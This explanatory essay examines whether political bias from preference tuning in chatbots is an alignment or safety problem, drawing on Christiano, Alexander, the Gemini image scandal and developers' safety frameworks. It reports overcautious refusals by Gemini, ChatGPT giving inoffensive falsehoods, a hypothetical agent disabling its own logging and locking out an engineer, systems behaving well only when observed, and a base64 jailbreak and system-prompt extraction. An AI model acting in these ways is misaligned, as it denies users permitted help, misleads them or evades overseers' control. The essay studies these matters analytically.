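# Political bias from preference tuning in chatbots, and whether it is a safety problem

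## How chatbots are trained on human preferences, and why their politics became a safety question

A chatbot is politically biased if its answers tend to favour one political side. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and similar products run on large language models, programs that learn statistical patterns from enormous amounts of text and use them to generate new text. Many studies have found that these models lean politically, mostly to the left. One suspected cause is preference tuning, in which the developer trains the model on judgments of which of two answers is better. This method came out of research on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. The dispute about chatbots' politics has therefore become connected to an older one about what AI safety is for.

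### From base model to chatbot

A developer first produces a base model through pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next word in passages of text, much of it from the internet. An algorithm corrects the model's errors over billions or trillions of examples by adjusting its weights, the internal numbers that determine its output. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts, pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

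A base model does little more than continue text. In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam (2026) gave unfinished sentences to two versions of Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model, from before and after Meta tuned it. The base model completed "Medicare for All would" with "be a disaster for the American people", but it completed a sentence about diversity programmes in the federal government with a defence of them, so its political slant changed with the opening words. The tuned version produced a neutral description in both cases.

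Developers want a model that answers questions, but next-word prediction does not directly reward that. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) described the method that became standard. The researchers, most of them at OpenAI, started with the base model GPT-3 and hired about 40 contractors to help turn it into InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. The first step was supervised fine-tuning, in which contractors wrote good answers to prompts and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts.

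Recognising a good answer is easier than writing one, so in the next stage contractors ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt. Each ranking gave between six and 36 comparisons between pairs of answers. From rankings on about 33,000 prompts, the researchers trained a reward model, a second model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number meant to predict how much the contractors would like the answer. InstructGPT then generated answers to prompts without human labels, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted InstructGPT's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The algorithm also penalised drifting too far from the supervised version, because a model trained hard to score well can learn to produce answers that the reward model mistakenly rates highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback,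 or RLHF. Contractors preferred the answers of a tuned model with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

Ouyang and colleagues were open about whose preferences shaped their model. The contractors were mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia, and they agreed with one another about 73% of the time. The researchers' own preferences also influenced the data, because they wrote the instructions and settled difficult cases in a shared chat room. OpenAI's customers influenced it too, since their requests supplied most of the prompts. To save money, only one contractor judged most of the comparisons, so the data usually didn't show whether a second person would have chosen differently. This matters little for a recipe but more for a question about abortion, and the same process handles both.

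Developers have since varied the method. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Meta used for Llama 3.1, trains the model on the same kind of comparisons but needs no separate reward model or reinforcement learning. In other versions, such as Anthropic's Constitutional AI, a language model replaces the contractors and judges answers against written principles. Anthropic also rewards Claude for answers that come close to a list of written character traits. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) lists several traits that concern politics, including the aim that nobody should be able to identify Claude as conservative or liberal.

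Recent models that reason at length before answering are also trained with rewards based on checking the result, such as whether a program passes its tests or a sum is correct. Contested political questions have no agreed answer to check against, so developers still depend on the judgments of people, or of models standing in for them.

After training, a developer can still change a model's behavior with a system prompt, a set of instructions that the model receives before the user's first message and that the user does not normally see. Anthropic, which publishes its system prompts, found that these instructions can substantially change Claude's political answers, though they do not always work. Two products built on the same model can therefore differ in their politics, and a researcher who queries a model directly may get answers that ordinary users never see. System prompts also make companies'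 models harder to compare. When Anthropic tested its models against competitors, it ran Grok 4 and Llama 4 with their system prompts and GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro without any.

### How ChatGPT joined the two subjects

Researchers first used RLHF to train simulated robots and programs that played Atari games, and later to improve summaries of text. OpenAI's alignment team developed InstructGPT and presented the work as part of a programme to align AI systems with human intentions. The team described RLHF as a building block in several proposals for aligning systems more capable than people, and valued InstructGPT partly because it let them try an alignment technique on a product with real customers.

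OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, having trained it in much the same way as InstructGPT. This training gave ChatGPT its tone of voice and its refusals, so most users were encountering the results of alignment research, usually without knowing it. Ouyang and colleagues had already seen this kind of effect in InstructGPT, which hedged too much even on simple questions. They suspected the cause was their own instruction to contractors to reward humility.

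Some users soon began to share answers they considered politically biased. In February 2023, OpenAI replied with *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?*, a post it filed under "Safety". The company accepted that many of the complaints were valid. It also released part of the guidelines for its human reviewers, which told them not to favour any political group, and described any biases that emerged regardless as "bugs, not features". It also named better methods of aligning AI with human values as a top priority. From then on, "alignment" covered both the partisan tone of chatbots and the control of much more powerful future systems.

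### What people mean by political bias

Anthropic acknowledges that political bias has no agreed definition. People use the term for at least three different things, and a model can have one without the others.

The clearest form of political bias is a stated position. For example, a user might ask whether the government should raise the minimum wage, and the chatbot might say yes, because nobody who works full time should live in poverty. Researchers often look for such positions with a forced-choice test, a questionnaire in which the model must agree, disagree or pick an option and cannot give a balanced answer. A model's political lean is the average direction, left or right, of the positions or arguments it produces on contested questions.

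An answer can also be slanted in its framing and emphasis without taking a position. Suppose a user asks what happened after a city introduced rent control. The chatbot writes three sentences about tenants who were able to stay in their homes, then adds that landlord groups "complain" about a fall in new building. Every statement may be accurate, but the tenants' side gets more space, and "complain" makes a claim about housing supply sound like a grievance. Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, treat this as a form of covert bias. They point out that each choice is defensible on its own, so the pattern is visible only across many answers.

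Slant of this sort may be more common than open advocacy. In *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), a preliminary audit from the Algorithms+Elections Project at Princeton University, 160 Americans asked their own ChatGPT accounts questions in the last days before the 2026 midterm elections. Two AI judges found an outright recommendation in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. The audit compared answers with ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations switched on and off, so it measured the effect of personalisation, not tuning. The partisan differences it found were small and seemed to come from what the answers emphasised.

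Unequal treatment is harder for a user to notice, because it appears only when someone compares two answers. Suppose one user asks for a speech in favour of stricter gun laws and gets five lively paragraphs. Another asks for a speech against them and gets two flat ones, with a reminder that the subject is sensitive and that other views exist. The chatbot has offered no opinion to either user. Phan and colleagues give a real example from OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It listed harms under ten headings when asked to criticise Christianity, but when asked to do the same for Islam, it declined to make what it called a blanket attack and offered a narrower critique of particular laws and movements.

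Fixing one of these problems can leave another in place or make it worse. For example, a chatbot that hedges every political answer treats both sides alike but is of little use to either, while one that argues wholeheartedly for whatever the user requests helps everyone equally but gives one-sided answers. Phan and colleagues therefore score balance of framing and helpfulness separately. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) divides the subject more finely, using five measures. Two of these are whether an answer dismisses the user's viewpoint and whether it repeats that viewpoint in stronger language.

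### What people mean by AI safety

In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) defend a broad definition of AI safety that includes any research project aiming to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. Under this definition, work on bias, misinformation and privacy counts as safety research, although they find that people in the field often treat it as marginal. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also covers a wide range of risks, from cyberattacks and biological weapons to unreliable products and lost jobs.

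In a second usage, called intent alignment, a system is aligned if it is trying to do what its designer or operator wants. This leaves open whether what they want is good, and whose wishes count when designer, operator and user disagree. Ouyang and colleagues had mainly the user in mind. They assumed that users want truthful and unbiased answers even when they do not ask for them, so they included avoiding bias in their definition of alignment.

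The narrowest usage is about keeping control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) explain that this could happen passively, as people delegate decisions that become too complex for them to oversee, or actively, if a system evades or resists oversight. They also separate control from alignment, since strong enough safeguards might contain a system whose aims are wrong. They reviewed 19 studies of properties that would make active loss of control possible, such as deception and self-preservation, in systems available up to mid-2025. They rated the evidence as "weakly plausible", which grades its quality and direction, and they warn against reading this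 as a low probability.

Concern about loss of control centres on AI agents, which are models that use tools such as a web browser, a file system or a company's servers to carry out long tasks with little supervision. Agentic risk is the risk that an AI system acting on its own pursues aims its operators did not intend, up to loss of human control. For example, a company might tell an agent to cut its computing bill. The agent finds that the most expensive servers are the ones that record its own actions, and it shuts them down. When an engineer restarts them, the agent locks the engineer out with an administrator's password it found in a shared folder. This damage does not depend on anyone reading the agent's output, whereas a slanted answer about rent control affects the world only through a reader.

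### Two research communities

These usages roughly follow a social division among researchers. The essay *Don’t slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023) describes two stereotyped camps and argues against taking them at face value. The camp usually called AI ethics grew out of work on algorithmic bias and fairness, critical theory and the social study of technology, and it concentrates on existing harms such as discrimination. The AI alignment camp has distant roots in control theory, and it concentrates on the possibility that powerful AI will escape human control. Many of its members come from the rationalist and effective altruist movements, whose followers try to reason carefully about how to do the most good.

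The ethics and alignment camps fell out in public in March 2023, when an open letter called for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful models. The letter drew more than 30,000 signatures and fierce criticism. People on the ethics side complained that speculation about extinction diverted money and attention from present harms, while those on the alignment side complained that their critics dismissed the danger without sound arguments. According to the essay, the main real disagreement is over how likely uncontrollable AI is, and both groups distrust technology companies' commitment to responsibility. Political bias in chatbots doesn't clearly belong to either camp, because the subject resembles the older work on biased algorithms but the training method under suspicion comes from alignment research.

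Definitions of safety also determine what public bodies work on. Meyer (2025) reported in *Fortune* that when the British government set up its AI Safety Institute in 2023, the institute focused partly on societal risks such as misinformation and bias. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute. The technology secretary told a parliamentary committee in a letter that the institute would not focus on "issues such as bias or freedom of speech", which others were addressing (UK government, 2025).

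### Four views, and the facts on which they depend

People who have thought about the politics of chatbots hold four main views of what kind of problem it is.

- Political bias is a separate matter from alignment: a developer's choice of what its chatbot says about politics is a product decision, and alignment is the technical problem of getting a system to follow its designer's choices, whatever they are.
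- Political bias is an alignment failure: developers ask for even-handed models and get models that lean, which makes the lean a visible case of training that misses its target.
- Political bias is a harm to society that safety work should cover: a slant repeated across an enormous number of conversations could distort public opinion, whether or not anyone intended it.
- No neutral chatbot exists to compare with: every way of answering a contested question involves political choices, so a lean is not in itself a defect.

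Part of this disagreement is about words and values, and no experiment will settle it. The rest turns on matters of fact:

- Does preference tuning cause the lean, or does the base model already have it?
- How large is the lean in current chatbots, and how much of it depends on the test?
- Do slanted answers change what people think?
- Does a lean in conversation carry over into what AI agents do?
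- Can developers train it out, and what else changes when they try?

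## The view that political bias is a separate matter from alignment

The clearest statement of this view is Paul Christiano's short essay *AI alignment is distinct from its near term applications* (December 2022). Christiano had helped develop RLHF, the method behind ChatGPT, at OpenAI before founding the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks from AI. OpenAI had released ChatGPT only weeks before the essay, and he worried about what people would conclude from it.

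### Christiano's argument

Christiano uses "alignment" to mean intent alignment, which he regards as a technical problem. He cares about it mainly because he thinks unaligned AI is reasonably likely to cause an irreversible catastrophe such as human extinction. He put the total risk at around 10–20%.

In 2022, Christiano called existing AI systems misaligned because they often did things their designers did not want, even though none could take over the world. ChatGPT made up facts and defended them when users objected. AI systems also made offensive remarks or helped people break the law, which the companies behind them did not want. Christiano thought researchers could usefully practise on these failures, since a technique that makes a chatbot honest today may help prevent much worse failures later.

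He then separates the ability to control a system's behavior from the choice of how it should behave. Suppose one company wants a chatbot that declines to discuss abortion, and another wants one that argues for a ban. Alignment in Christiano's sense has succeeded if each company gets the chatbot it wants. Developers would decide whether their products write sexual content or comment on current politics, customers would choose among the products, and legislators would set limits. Christiano has personal opinions about such decisions, but he doesn't think that pushing for any of them is part of an alignment researcher's job. He does want to influence the decision whether to build and deploy systems that carry a significant risk of killing everyone, but no others.

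Companies were using alignment techniques to make their chatbots extremely cautious and inoffensive. Christiano feared that if they presented these chatbots as the great successes of alignment, people who found them irritating would equate the whole field with "making AI systems inoffensive" and turn against it. Work meant to prevent a catastrophe would then lose support because of anger at a company's content policy. He pointed out that these policy decisions attract unusual scrutiny because anyone can query a model many times and publish the results, but he did not accuse the companies of getting their policies wrong.

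In a related discussion, Christiano said that nearly everything he cares about in his research depends on very simple aspects of human preferences, and little of it on inferring the subtleties of people's values. A method for getting the tone of an answer on gun control exactly right would therefore add little to his project. He also expected rules against catastrophic risk to look very different from rules against discrimination. Stephen Casper, another safety researcher, shared the worry about a backlash but rejected the idea that work on existential safety is separate from work on present-day systems.

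### Objections from readers, and Christiano's answers

One reader thought the backlash had already begun, though over sexual content rather than politics. Stability AI, which makes the image generator Stable Diffusion, had delayed version 2.0 to retrain it on pictures without it. According to the reader, many users decided in response that they needed to train their own models, and at least one person bought a machine with four high-end AI chips to do so. This is an anecdote about hobbyists, but it fits the mechanism Christiano described.

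Another reader questioned whether customers would have much choice. If everyone could find a chatbot they liked, the reader argued, nobody would have a reason to revolt. A backlash would make sense only if a few large companies built all the competitive models and made every one too timid. But AI would then also concentrate power in those companies or in governments, and people could reasonably object to a technique that helps designers get what they want. The reader suggested working instead on AI that pursues the values of humanity as a whole.

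Christiano doubted the first part. He argued that people get politically worked up about things that don't affect them, and that someone who finds most houses ugly will be unhappy even after finding a nice one. He expected a small number of enormous training runs, but thought competition would keep developers' profits reasonable. He thought the main reason to fear concentrated power is that AI may make human labour nearly worthless, which could happen with any number of developers. He also found it implausible that a technique could make AI serve all of humanity but be useless for making it serve only some people.

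The reader then argued that companies that compete on price could still collude in other ways, "such as indoctrinating their AIs with the same ideology", and that governments might encourage them. The companies would then have cultural power like that of universities, the press and social media, but more concentrated. Christiano answered that this would probably be illegal if the companies were following their own preferences and not their customers', though he named no law that would forbid it. He added that it would make them an obvious political target. He thought it was most likely to happen as a move by whichever faction was already winning a wider political conflict. He advised the losing side to oppose AI development itself, because hoping that nobody can control AI would not help them.

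A third objection came from a reader who wrote that AI developers had different values from their own, so AI aligned with the developers would certainly not do what the reader wanted, whereas AI that was not aligned with them might. The reader concluded that "AI Developer Alignment" was the problem to solve first. Christiano replied that people with different values can still build products you like, and that you can choose the ones you like best, as in most markets.

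This reply assumes that the products differ. Christiano and his critics discussed collusion, but chatbots could also end up alike without it if companies train on similar text and hire similar raters. Most of the studies that find a lean find it on the same side. If they are right, a conservative customer may have less choice than Christiano's account suggests.

### Disputes over the words

Other people concerned with catastrophic risk soon complained that the confusion Christiano feared had happened. In February 2024 Google's Gemini caused a scandal when its image generator drew people of various races in Nazi uniforms and refused many requests for pictures of white people. Its text version would sometimes argue one side of a question and lecture users who asked for the other. By then Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to warn that advanced AI could kill everyone, had given up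 on the term "AI safety". He thought "AI alignment" was worth saving, but he preferred "AI notkilleveryoneism" where he could get away with it, because people had co-opted "alignment" too, to mean "systems that scold users".

David Krueger, a founding research director of the British government's AI Safety Institute, gives a similar account of the term "safety" in *"Alignment" and "Safety", part one*. He writes that people have conflated it with "wokeness", and that the Trump administration and technology interests have used this to dismiss widely held worries about unemployment, killer robots and extinction. He thinks developers made this easier by concentrating their early safety work on racial and gender bias, although later studies found the models biased against conservatives. He isn't sure how well the tactic has worked, but he thinks it led to some rebranding of the field as "AI security".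 His account is one insider's impression, but it is the closest thing to evidence that Christiano's prediction came true.

The complaint that outsiders distorted a clear term is only partly fair. Christiano himself has acknowledged that "alignment" never meant only stopping AI from killing everyone. He first came across the word in the computer scientist Stuart Russell's work, where "value alignment" meant fitting an AI system's objectives to the values of the human race. Under that definition, a chatbot that favours one party's values over another's could well have an alignment problem.

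The essay *AI Alignment is a dangerously overloaded term* proposes replacing "alignment" with two terms. "Aimability" means getting AI to do what its developer or user intends, whether good or bad, while "goalcraft" means working out which goals would lead to the best outcomes. According to the essay, almost all technical work on alignment is about aimability. In these terms, Christiano's claim is that a chatbot's politics are a question of goalcraft, and that people should not judge aimability by how they feel about the goals.

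The choice of goals remains just as important if political bias is treated as separate from alignment. In *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*, Krueger agrees that a system can follow its developer's intentions without sharing anyone else's values, but he warns researchers not to assume that solving alignment would remove the danger. Someone still has to decide whose intentions count, and Krueger expects that competition between companies may determine this more than anything people care about.

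### The separation as British policy

*Experts 'deeply concerned' as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* (The Independent, 2025) reports that Rishi Sunak, the prime minister who set up the AI Safety Institute, said it would explore everything from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme risks. When the UK government renamed the institute in February 2025 and dropped bias from its focus, officials played down the change in remarks that do not fit easily with Sunak's statement. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said the institute's work "won't change", and Ian Hogarth, its chair, said it had focused on security from the start.

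In his letter to the Commons science committee ten days later, Kyle (2025) gave several reasons. He wrote that the new name matched what the public expects of such an organisation, and that the AI abilities most relevant to national security had clearly grown over the previous 18 months. He also said other parts of his department were already dealing with bias through the Fairness Innovation Challenge and work on AI assurance, which checks that organisations adopt AI responsibly. He did not mention any quarrel over "woke" chatbots, so his letter neither confirms nor rules out the pressure that Krueger describes.

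The institute's remit now covers the use of AI for chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. Kyle told it to test models from any source, open or closed. He also kept the risk that concerns Christiano most. Citing the 2025 *International AI Safety Report*, he wrote that danger might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse AI.

This arrangement leaves it unclear who is responsible for political bias in chatbots. The Fairness Innovation Challenge supports work on "bias and discrimination", which seems to describe a hiring program that marks down women better than a chatbot that favours one party's tax policy. The critics were also concerned about discrimination. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies AI and society, told The Independent that the change could leave unaddressed many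 harms the government had promised to tackle. He pointed to scandals over biased AI in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain, and warned that neglecting bias could turn the public against AI. Christiano had feared nearly the reverse, that people would turn against alignment because companies used it to make chatbots inoffensive. Both predictions could be right, since Birtwistle's concerns people whom algorithms have treated unfairly and Christiano's concerns users who are tired of lectures.

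Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking organisation Full Fact made a criticism more directly relevant to chatbots. He said that if the government stops examining what data companies use to train their models, it risks leaving decisions about that data to the most powerful internet platforms. Christiano is content to let developers make such choices as long as customers can go elsewhere and legislators can intervene. But legislators need to know what the developers chose, and an institute with access to the models could have helped them find out.

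The AI Now Institute, an American research organisation often critical of the industry, did not object to the UK AI Security Institute dropping bias from its work. AI Now's chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, was concerned about the UK institute's new partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory. She warned that superficial checks "under the banner of security" could let models into military use before they were ready, and she asked for independent evaluation, insulated from industry partnerships.

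### What developers' safety frameworks cover

Large AI developers publish safety frameworks that set out the dangers they watch for and the precautions they will take as models become more capable. Companies wrote the first ones voluntarily. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the frameworks have since served as a foundation for laws including California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. The dangers they leave out are therefore a fair guide to what the industry, and increasingly lawmakers, consider outside the core of AI safety.

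None of the main frameworks lists political bias. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company reserves "catastrophic risk" for the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence or the fundamental destabilisation of global systems. It sets thresholds for four developments:

- models that help people with basic technical training to make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons
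- models that can replace the rare experts needed to design new ones
- misaligned models with enough access and skill to carry out damaging sabotage
- models that automate research in key fields, above all research on AI itself.

Anthropic calls other risks important too, but it leaves them to its usage policy and its research on societal impacts.

This framework could still cover some political bias. Before its models can automate AI research, Anthropic plans to keep records of all its critical development work and search them for suspicious behaviour by staff and for training that departs from Claude's published principles. Such a search would presumably reveal an employee who had secretly trained Claude to follow a party line. The company also recommends that developers at this stage restrict what even their chief executives can do with the models. These measures partly provide the "developer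 alignment" that Christiano's reader asked for, although they address catastrophic misuse, not the ordinary slant of a public chatbot.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas of ability that could lead to severe harm. Fortune (2025) summarised the dangers as helping someone make a biological weapon, helping hackers, and models that improve themselves and escape human control. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, OpenAI counts an ability as a risk only if the danger is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible. A political lean is unlikely to meet all five conditions. Researchers can measure it at least roughly, but newspapers have had political leanings for centuries, so it may not count as novel. A slow drift in readers' opinions is also neither immediate nor clearly irreversible.

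OpenAI published the second document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, in May 2026 to meet new legal requirements (OpenAI, 2026). It covers cyberattacks, weapons, loss of control and "harmful manipulation". The last of these comes closest to politics, since it includes influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns to manipulate public opinion. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory. It has defined levels of severity for the other three risks but not for this one, and it expects monitoring after release to work better than testing beforehand. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own framework in September 2025, for models that people could misuse to substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings. Both companies are concerned with people using models to manipulate others. A chatbot that gives landlords' arguments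 less space than tenants' does not fit that description unless somebody planned the imbalance.

California's SB 53 is narrower still. It applies to the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve a model that helps create weapons of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades its developer's or user's control. A political lean spread across millions of conversations does not involve a single incident of this kind.

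These frameworks support Christiano's conclusion, but for a different reason. The companies and legislators sort risks by how much damage they could do, whereas Christiano separates a technical problem from the choices people make after solving it. The two tests can produce opposite results. A government might cause severe harm by using an obedient, perfectly aligned model to flood an election with propaganda. A chatbot that leans slightly left against its developer's wishes would be misaligned but, on most estimates, far from catastrophic. Bias may therefore be an alignment failure even if frameworks for catastrophic risk leave it out.

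### What depends on the developer's intentions

Christiano's separation works well when developers get the politics they intend. Suppose a company tells its contractors to prefer answers sympathetic to one party and gets a partisan chatbot. Customers may leave, journalists may object and legislators may act, but the company has shown that it can steer its model. The chatbot's bias is not evidence that the company would lose control of a more powerful model.

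An unintended lean is harder to reconcile with this view because it is misalignment by Christiano's own definition. He gave offensive remarks as an example of misalignment because the companies would have preferred their models not to make them. OpenAI and Anthropic both say they want politically even-handed chatbots. If their models lean anyway, as some comparisons of models before and after tuning suggest, the companies have missed their target. Christiano also wrote that people should be able to choose the properties of AI systems and not leave them to "technical contingencies of how AI is trained", which would include an accidental lean.

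Many real cases fall between these two. A company may ask for neutrality but hire raters who reward something else, so the model follows the raters' preferences and not the company's. One of Christiano's readers wanted OpenAI to state prominently that ChatGPT was aligned to the raters the company had selected, so that angry users would blame OpenAI and not the idea of steering a model. A company may also find in its own tests that training has accidentally given the model a political lean, and decide to release it anyway.

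Outsiders often can't tell which of these happened. Gemini's strange pictures apparently came from an instruction to add diversity, which Google's system inserted into users' requests whether or not it made sense. Google said it had made a mistake, while some critics believed it had wanted roughly this result until the public noticed. Developers face a similar difficulty, which Krueger calls the assurance problem. They shape a model through trial and error and have no proven way to check afterwards what goals it has learned. When a company says its chatbot has the politics it intended, it is making a judgment from tests that may miss things.

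Christiano could accept all this and keep most of his argument. He argued that opinions about a company's content policy should not decide what people think of alignment, and he never said that today's chatbots were aligned. A method that fails to produce perfect balance on abortion, where raters disagree and nobody has a set of correct answers, might still teach a model people's much simpler preference for staying alive and in charge. Whether small failures in politics are a sign of larger ones elsewhere depends on how training generalises, which a definition of alignment cannot tell us.

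## The view that political bias is an alignment failure

Some people who worry about advanced AI think that small failures like political bias point to larger ones. A company might train a chatbot to be even-handed and get one that leans politically, then a few years later train an agent to stay within its permissions and get one that locks an engineer out of a server. On this view, the company has failed in the same way both times, with higher stakes the second time. People can hold this view without believing that a slanted answer about rent control is dangerous in itself.

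### The argument in six premises

The argument has no standard statement, but its parts recur in essays and blog posts. Put together, they look like this:

1. The main developers want their chatbots to treat political sides evenly.
2. Their chatbots lean anyway, and training is at least part of the cause.
3. The developers did not predict the lean, and they learned of it largely from the public.
4. Developers use the same kind of training to shape the behavior of AI agents, and they have no reliable way to check what a model has learned from it.
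5. A method that misses its target where mistakes are easy to see will probably also miss where they are hard to see.
6. A miss of this kind in a powerful enough agent could be catastrophic.

If all six claims hold, a political lean is an early, low-stakes example of the failure that could one day cause people to lose control of AI.

The first four premises are factual claims. Company records could show what developers wanted and what surprised them, and experiments can test what training does to a model and how well anyone can check the result. The fifth is a judgment about how strongly one failure suggests another, though experiments can make it more or less plausible. The sixth is a forecast that depends on how much power people give to AI agents.

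The argument depends most on the fifth premise. Its supporters can point to a common cause. A developer can't write down exactly what it wants, so it trains the model on a substitute, such as raters' choices between answers, and the model learns whatever earns a high score. The substitute can differ from the developer's aim whether the task is to explain abortion law or to tidy a company's files. The main reason for doubt, suggested by Christiano's position, is that a method that fails to achieve a vague aim such as political balance may still achieve a clear one.

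### Alexander's essay on companies and their chatbots

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who often writes about AI risk, published an early version of this case on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, in December 2022. His main example was racist output, roughly the opposite of the left-wing lean that later studies found. He asked readers to set aside whether they thought preventing it was vital or "incredibly cringe". His concern was that OpenAI had tried very hard to prevent it and failed.

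ChatGPT sometimes failed in ways a person wouldn't. It would explain how to hotwire a car if the request was written in base64, a code that turns text into strings of letters and digits, but not if the user asked plainly. Alexander took this as evidence that the problem was more than a model copying racists on the internet. He also cited Redwood Research, a safety organisation that tried to train a story-writing model never to describe violence. Redwood needed about 6,000 examples of failures to halve the failure rate, and clever prompts could still get around the training. Alexander guessed that another 6,000 might halve the rate again without it ever reaching zero.

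Alexander then described how this training could produce a slanted answer. He didn't know OpenAI's instructions to its raters, but he assumed that the raters rewarded answers for being helpful, true and inoffensive. These goals sometimes conflict. When asked whether men are taller than women on average, ChatGPT gave what he called an inoffensive lie. Punishing such lies might bring back offensive answers, and punishing those might bring back unhelpful ones, so a carelessly trained model could keep cycling through these faults.

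Alexander still expected OpenAI to solve its public relations problem by collecting the failures that users found and training them away. He thought this might work for several more products. It would stop working once a single failure was disastrous, because nobody could learn from it in time, or once a system was clever enough to behave well only while people were watching. He wrote that people at the companies freely admitted they had no better technique ready for much smarter systems. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about AI catastrophe, takes a similar position in *AI Developers Have Very Limited Ability to Control AIs*. It quotes OpenAI's 2023 statement that people "won't be able to reliably supervise AI systems much smarter than us".

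Political bias is also weaker evidence because a system might behave well only when observed. Anyone can collect transcripts that reveal a political lean, and the developer can train on them, but a system that hides its aims would produce good transcripts. A company could therefore remove all political bias and still not know whether it could catch a deceptive agent. Some political bias is also hard to detect, since the covert bias that Phan and colleagues measured appears only when someone compares many answers. Defenders of the argument can also reply that companies that miss visible errors are unlikely to find hidden ones. That is a reasonable criticism of the companies' testing, but it doesn't show that a chatbot's political bias and an agent's scheming have the same cause.

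Alexander ended by urging people who want less racist AI and people who fear being killed by AI to become allies, because neither group will get what it wants until companies can control their systems. Christiano, writing the same month, wanted the public to see the two causes as separate.

### The Gemini pictures of February 2024

The best-known example for this argument is the scandal over Google's Gemini. In early February 2024, Google let the chatbot create pictures of people, and about three weeks later users began sharing the results. One had asked for a "historically accurate depiction of a medieval British king" and another for a German soldier in 1943. Ars Technica's *Google’s hidden AI diversity prompts lead to outcry over historically inaccurate images* (2024) showed both sets of pictures, which included kings and soldiers of several races. The Dispatch, a conservative American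 magazine, reported that Gemini drew mostly non-white people when users asked for Swedes. Gemini also refused to make a picture in the style of the painter Norman Rockwell, on the grounds that his work "idealized" America. Fortune (2024) reported that Google switched off pictures of people on 22 February.

The next day Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president at Google, published an explanation titled *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024). He wrote that Google had tuned the feature to avoid known traps, such as violent or sexual images and pictures of real people. Google also wanted a request for football players or someone walking a dog to produce a range of people, because Gemini had users all over the world. Raghavan described two unintended results. The tuning didn't allow for requests where a range made no sense, such as those set in a particular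 historical period. Over time, the model also became far too cautious and refused harmless requests that it wrongly treated as sensitive.

He did not mention hidden instructions, which probably explain most of the strange pictures. Image generators tend to reproduce the most common patterns in their training data, so a request for a chief executive usually produces a picture of a white man. In July 2022 OpenAI began to counter this by secretly adding words such as "Black" or "female" to users' requests. Google seems to have done something similar with Gemini. The Dispatch quoted a reported instruction, worded as though the user had written it, that told the system to "explicitly specify different genders and ethnicities if I forgot to do so" and not to reveal these guidelines. Someone on X had apparently got Gemini to disclose this instruction, which is weak evidence because chatbots make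 things up. But users also found that if they asked for a king "with a sign that says", the added words sometimes appeared on the sign.

Margaret Mitchell, a former co-leader of Google's AI ethics team, suggested in Anchorage Daily News' *Google takes down Gemini AI image generator* (2024) that Google might also have generated many pictures and prioritized those showing darker skin. Google did not answer the newspaper's questions, so outsiders can't say how much each method contributed.

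The source of each fault matters for the six-premise argument. If a hidden instruction produced the images of medieval kings, the system followed its instructions, and Google failed to consider how they would apply to kings. Almost anyone who read the instruction could have predicted the result. The refusals are better evidence for the argument. If Raghavan's account is right, Google trained the model to be careful about some requests and it became cautious about others too, which is the sort of unplanned learning that worries alignment researchers. Google published no data that would let anyone check this account.

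Gemini's written answers also had problems that instructions about pictures could not explain. It declined to write a job advertisement for an oil company, and it equivocated when users asked it to compare a right-wing activist with Hitler. The Dispatch blamed RLHF, reasoning that a largely left-leaning company had passed on its outlook through the people who judged the answers. This is plausible, but the magazine did not compare Gemini before and after tuning, and it admitted that it couldn't tell whether the bias was accidental or deliberate.

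### How commentators read the episode

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter about AI, concluded that Google had released one of the world's most advanced models while it was obviously misaligned. Users could expose the fault with simple requests. He thought Google had started with a model biased in one direction and pushed it in the other, hoping that the two errors would cancel out. He called the outcome "the best kind of disaster", because nobody was hurt and Google could fix it, but he warned that the next such error might have worse consequences. Yishan Wong, a former chief executive of Reddit, argued that it would be more alarming if Google had not meant its model to draw multiracial Nazis, because Google would then have much less control over its product than people assumed.

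Jack Krawczyk, who led work on Gemini at Google, promised further tuning for historical subjects and called this "part of the alignment process - iteration on feedback", according to Ars Technica. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, told employees in a memo that some of Gemini's responses had "shown bias" and that this was "completely unacceptable". Michigan Public (2024) reported that he also promised better evaluations and red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to provoke bad behavior. These statements suggest that Google missed the problem before release, though they don't prove that nobody at the company had noticed it.

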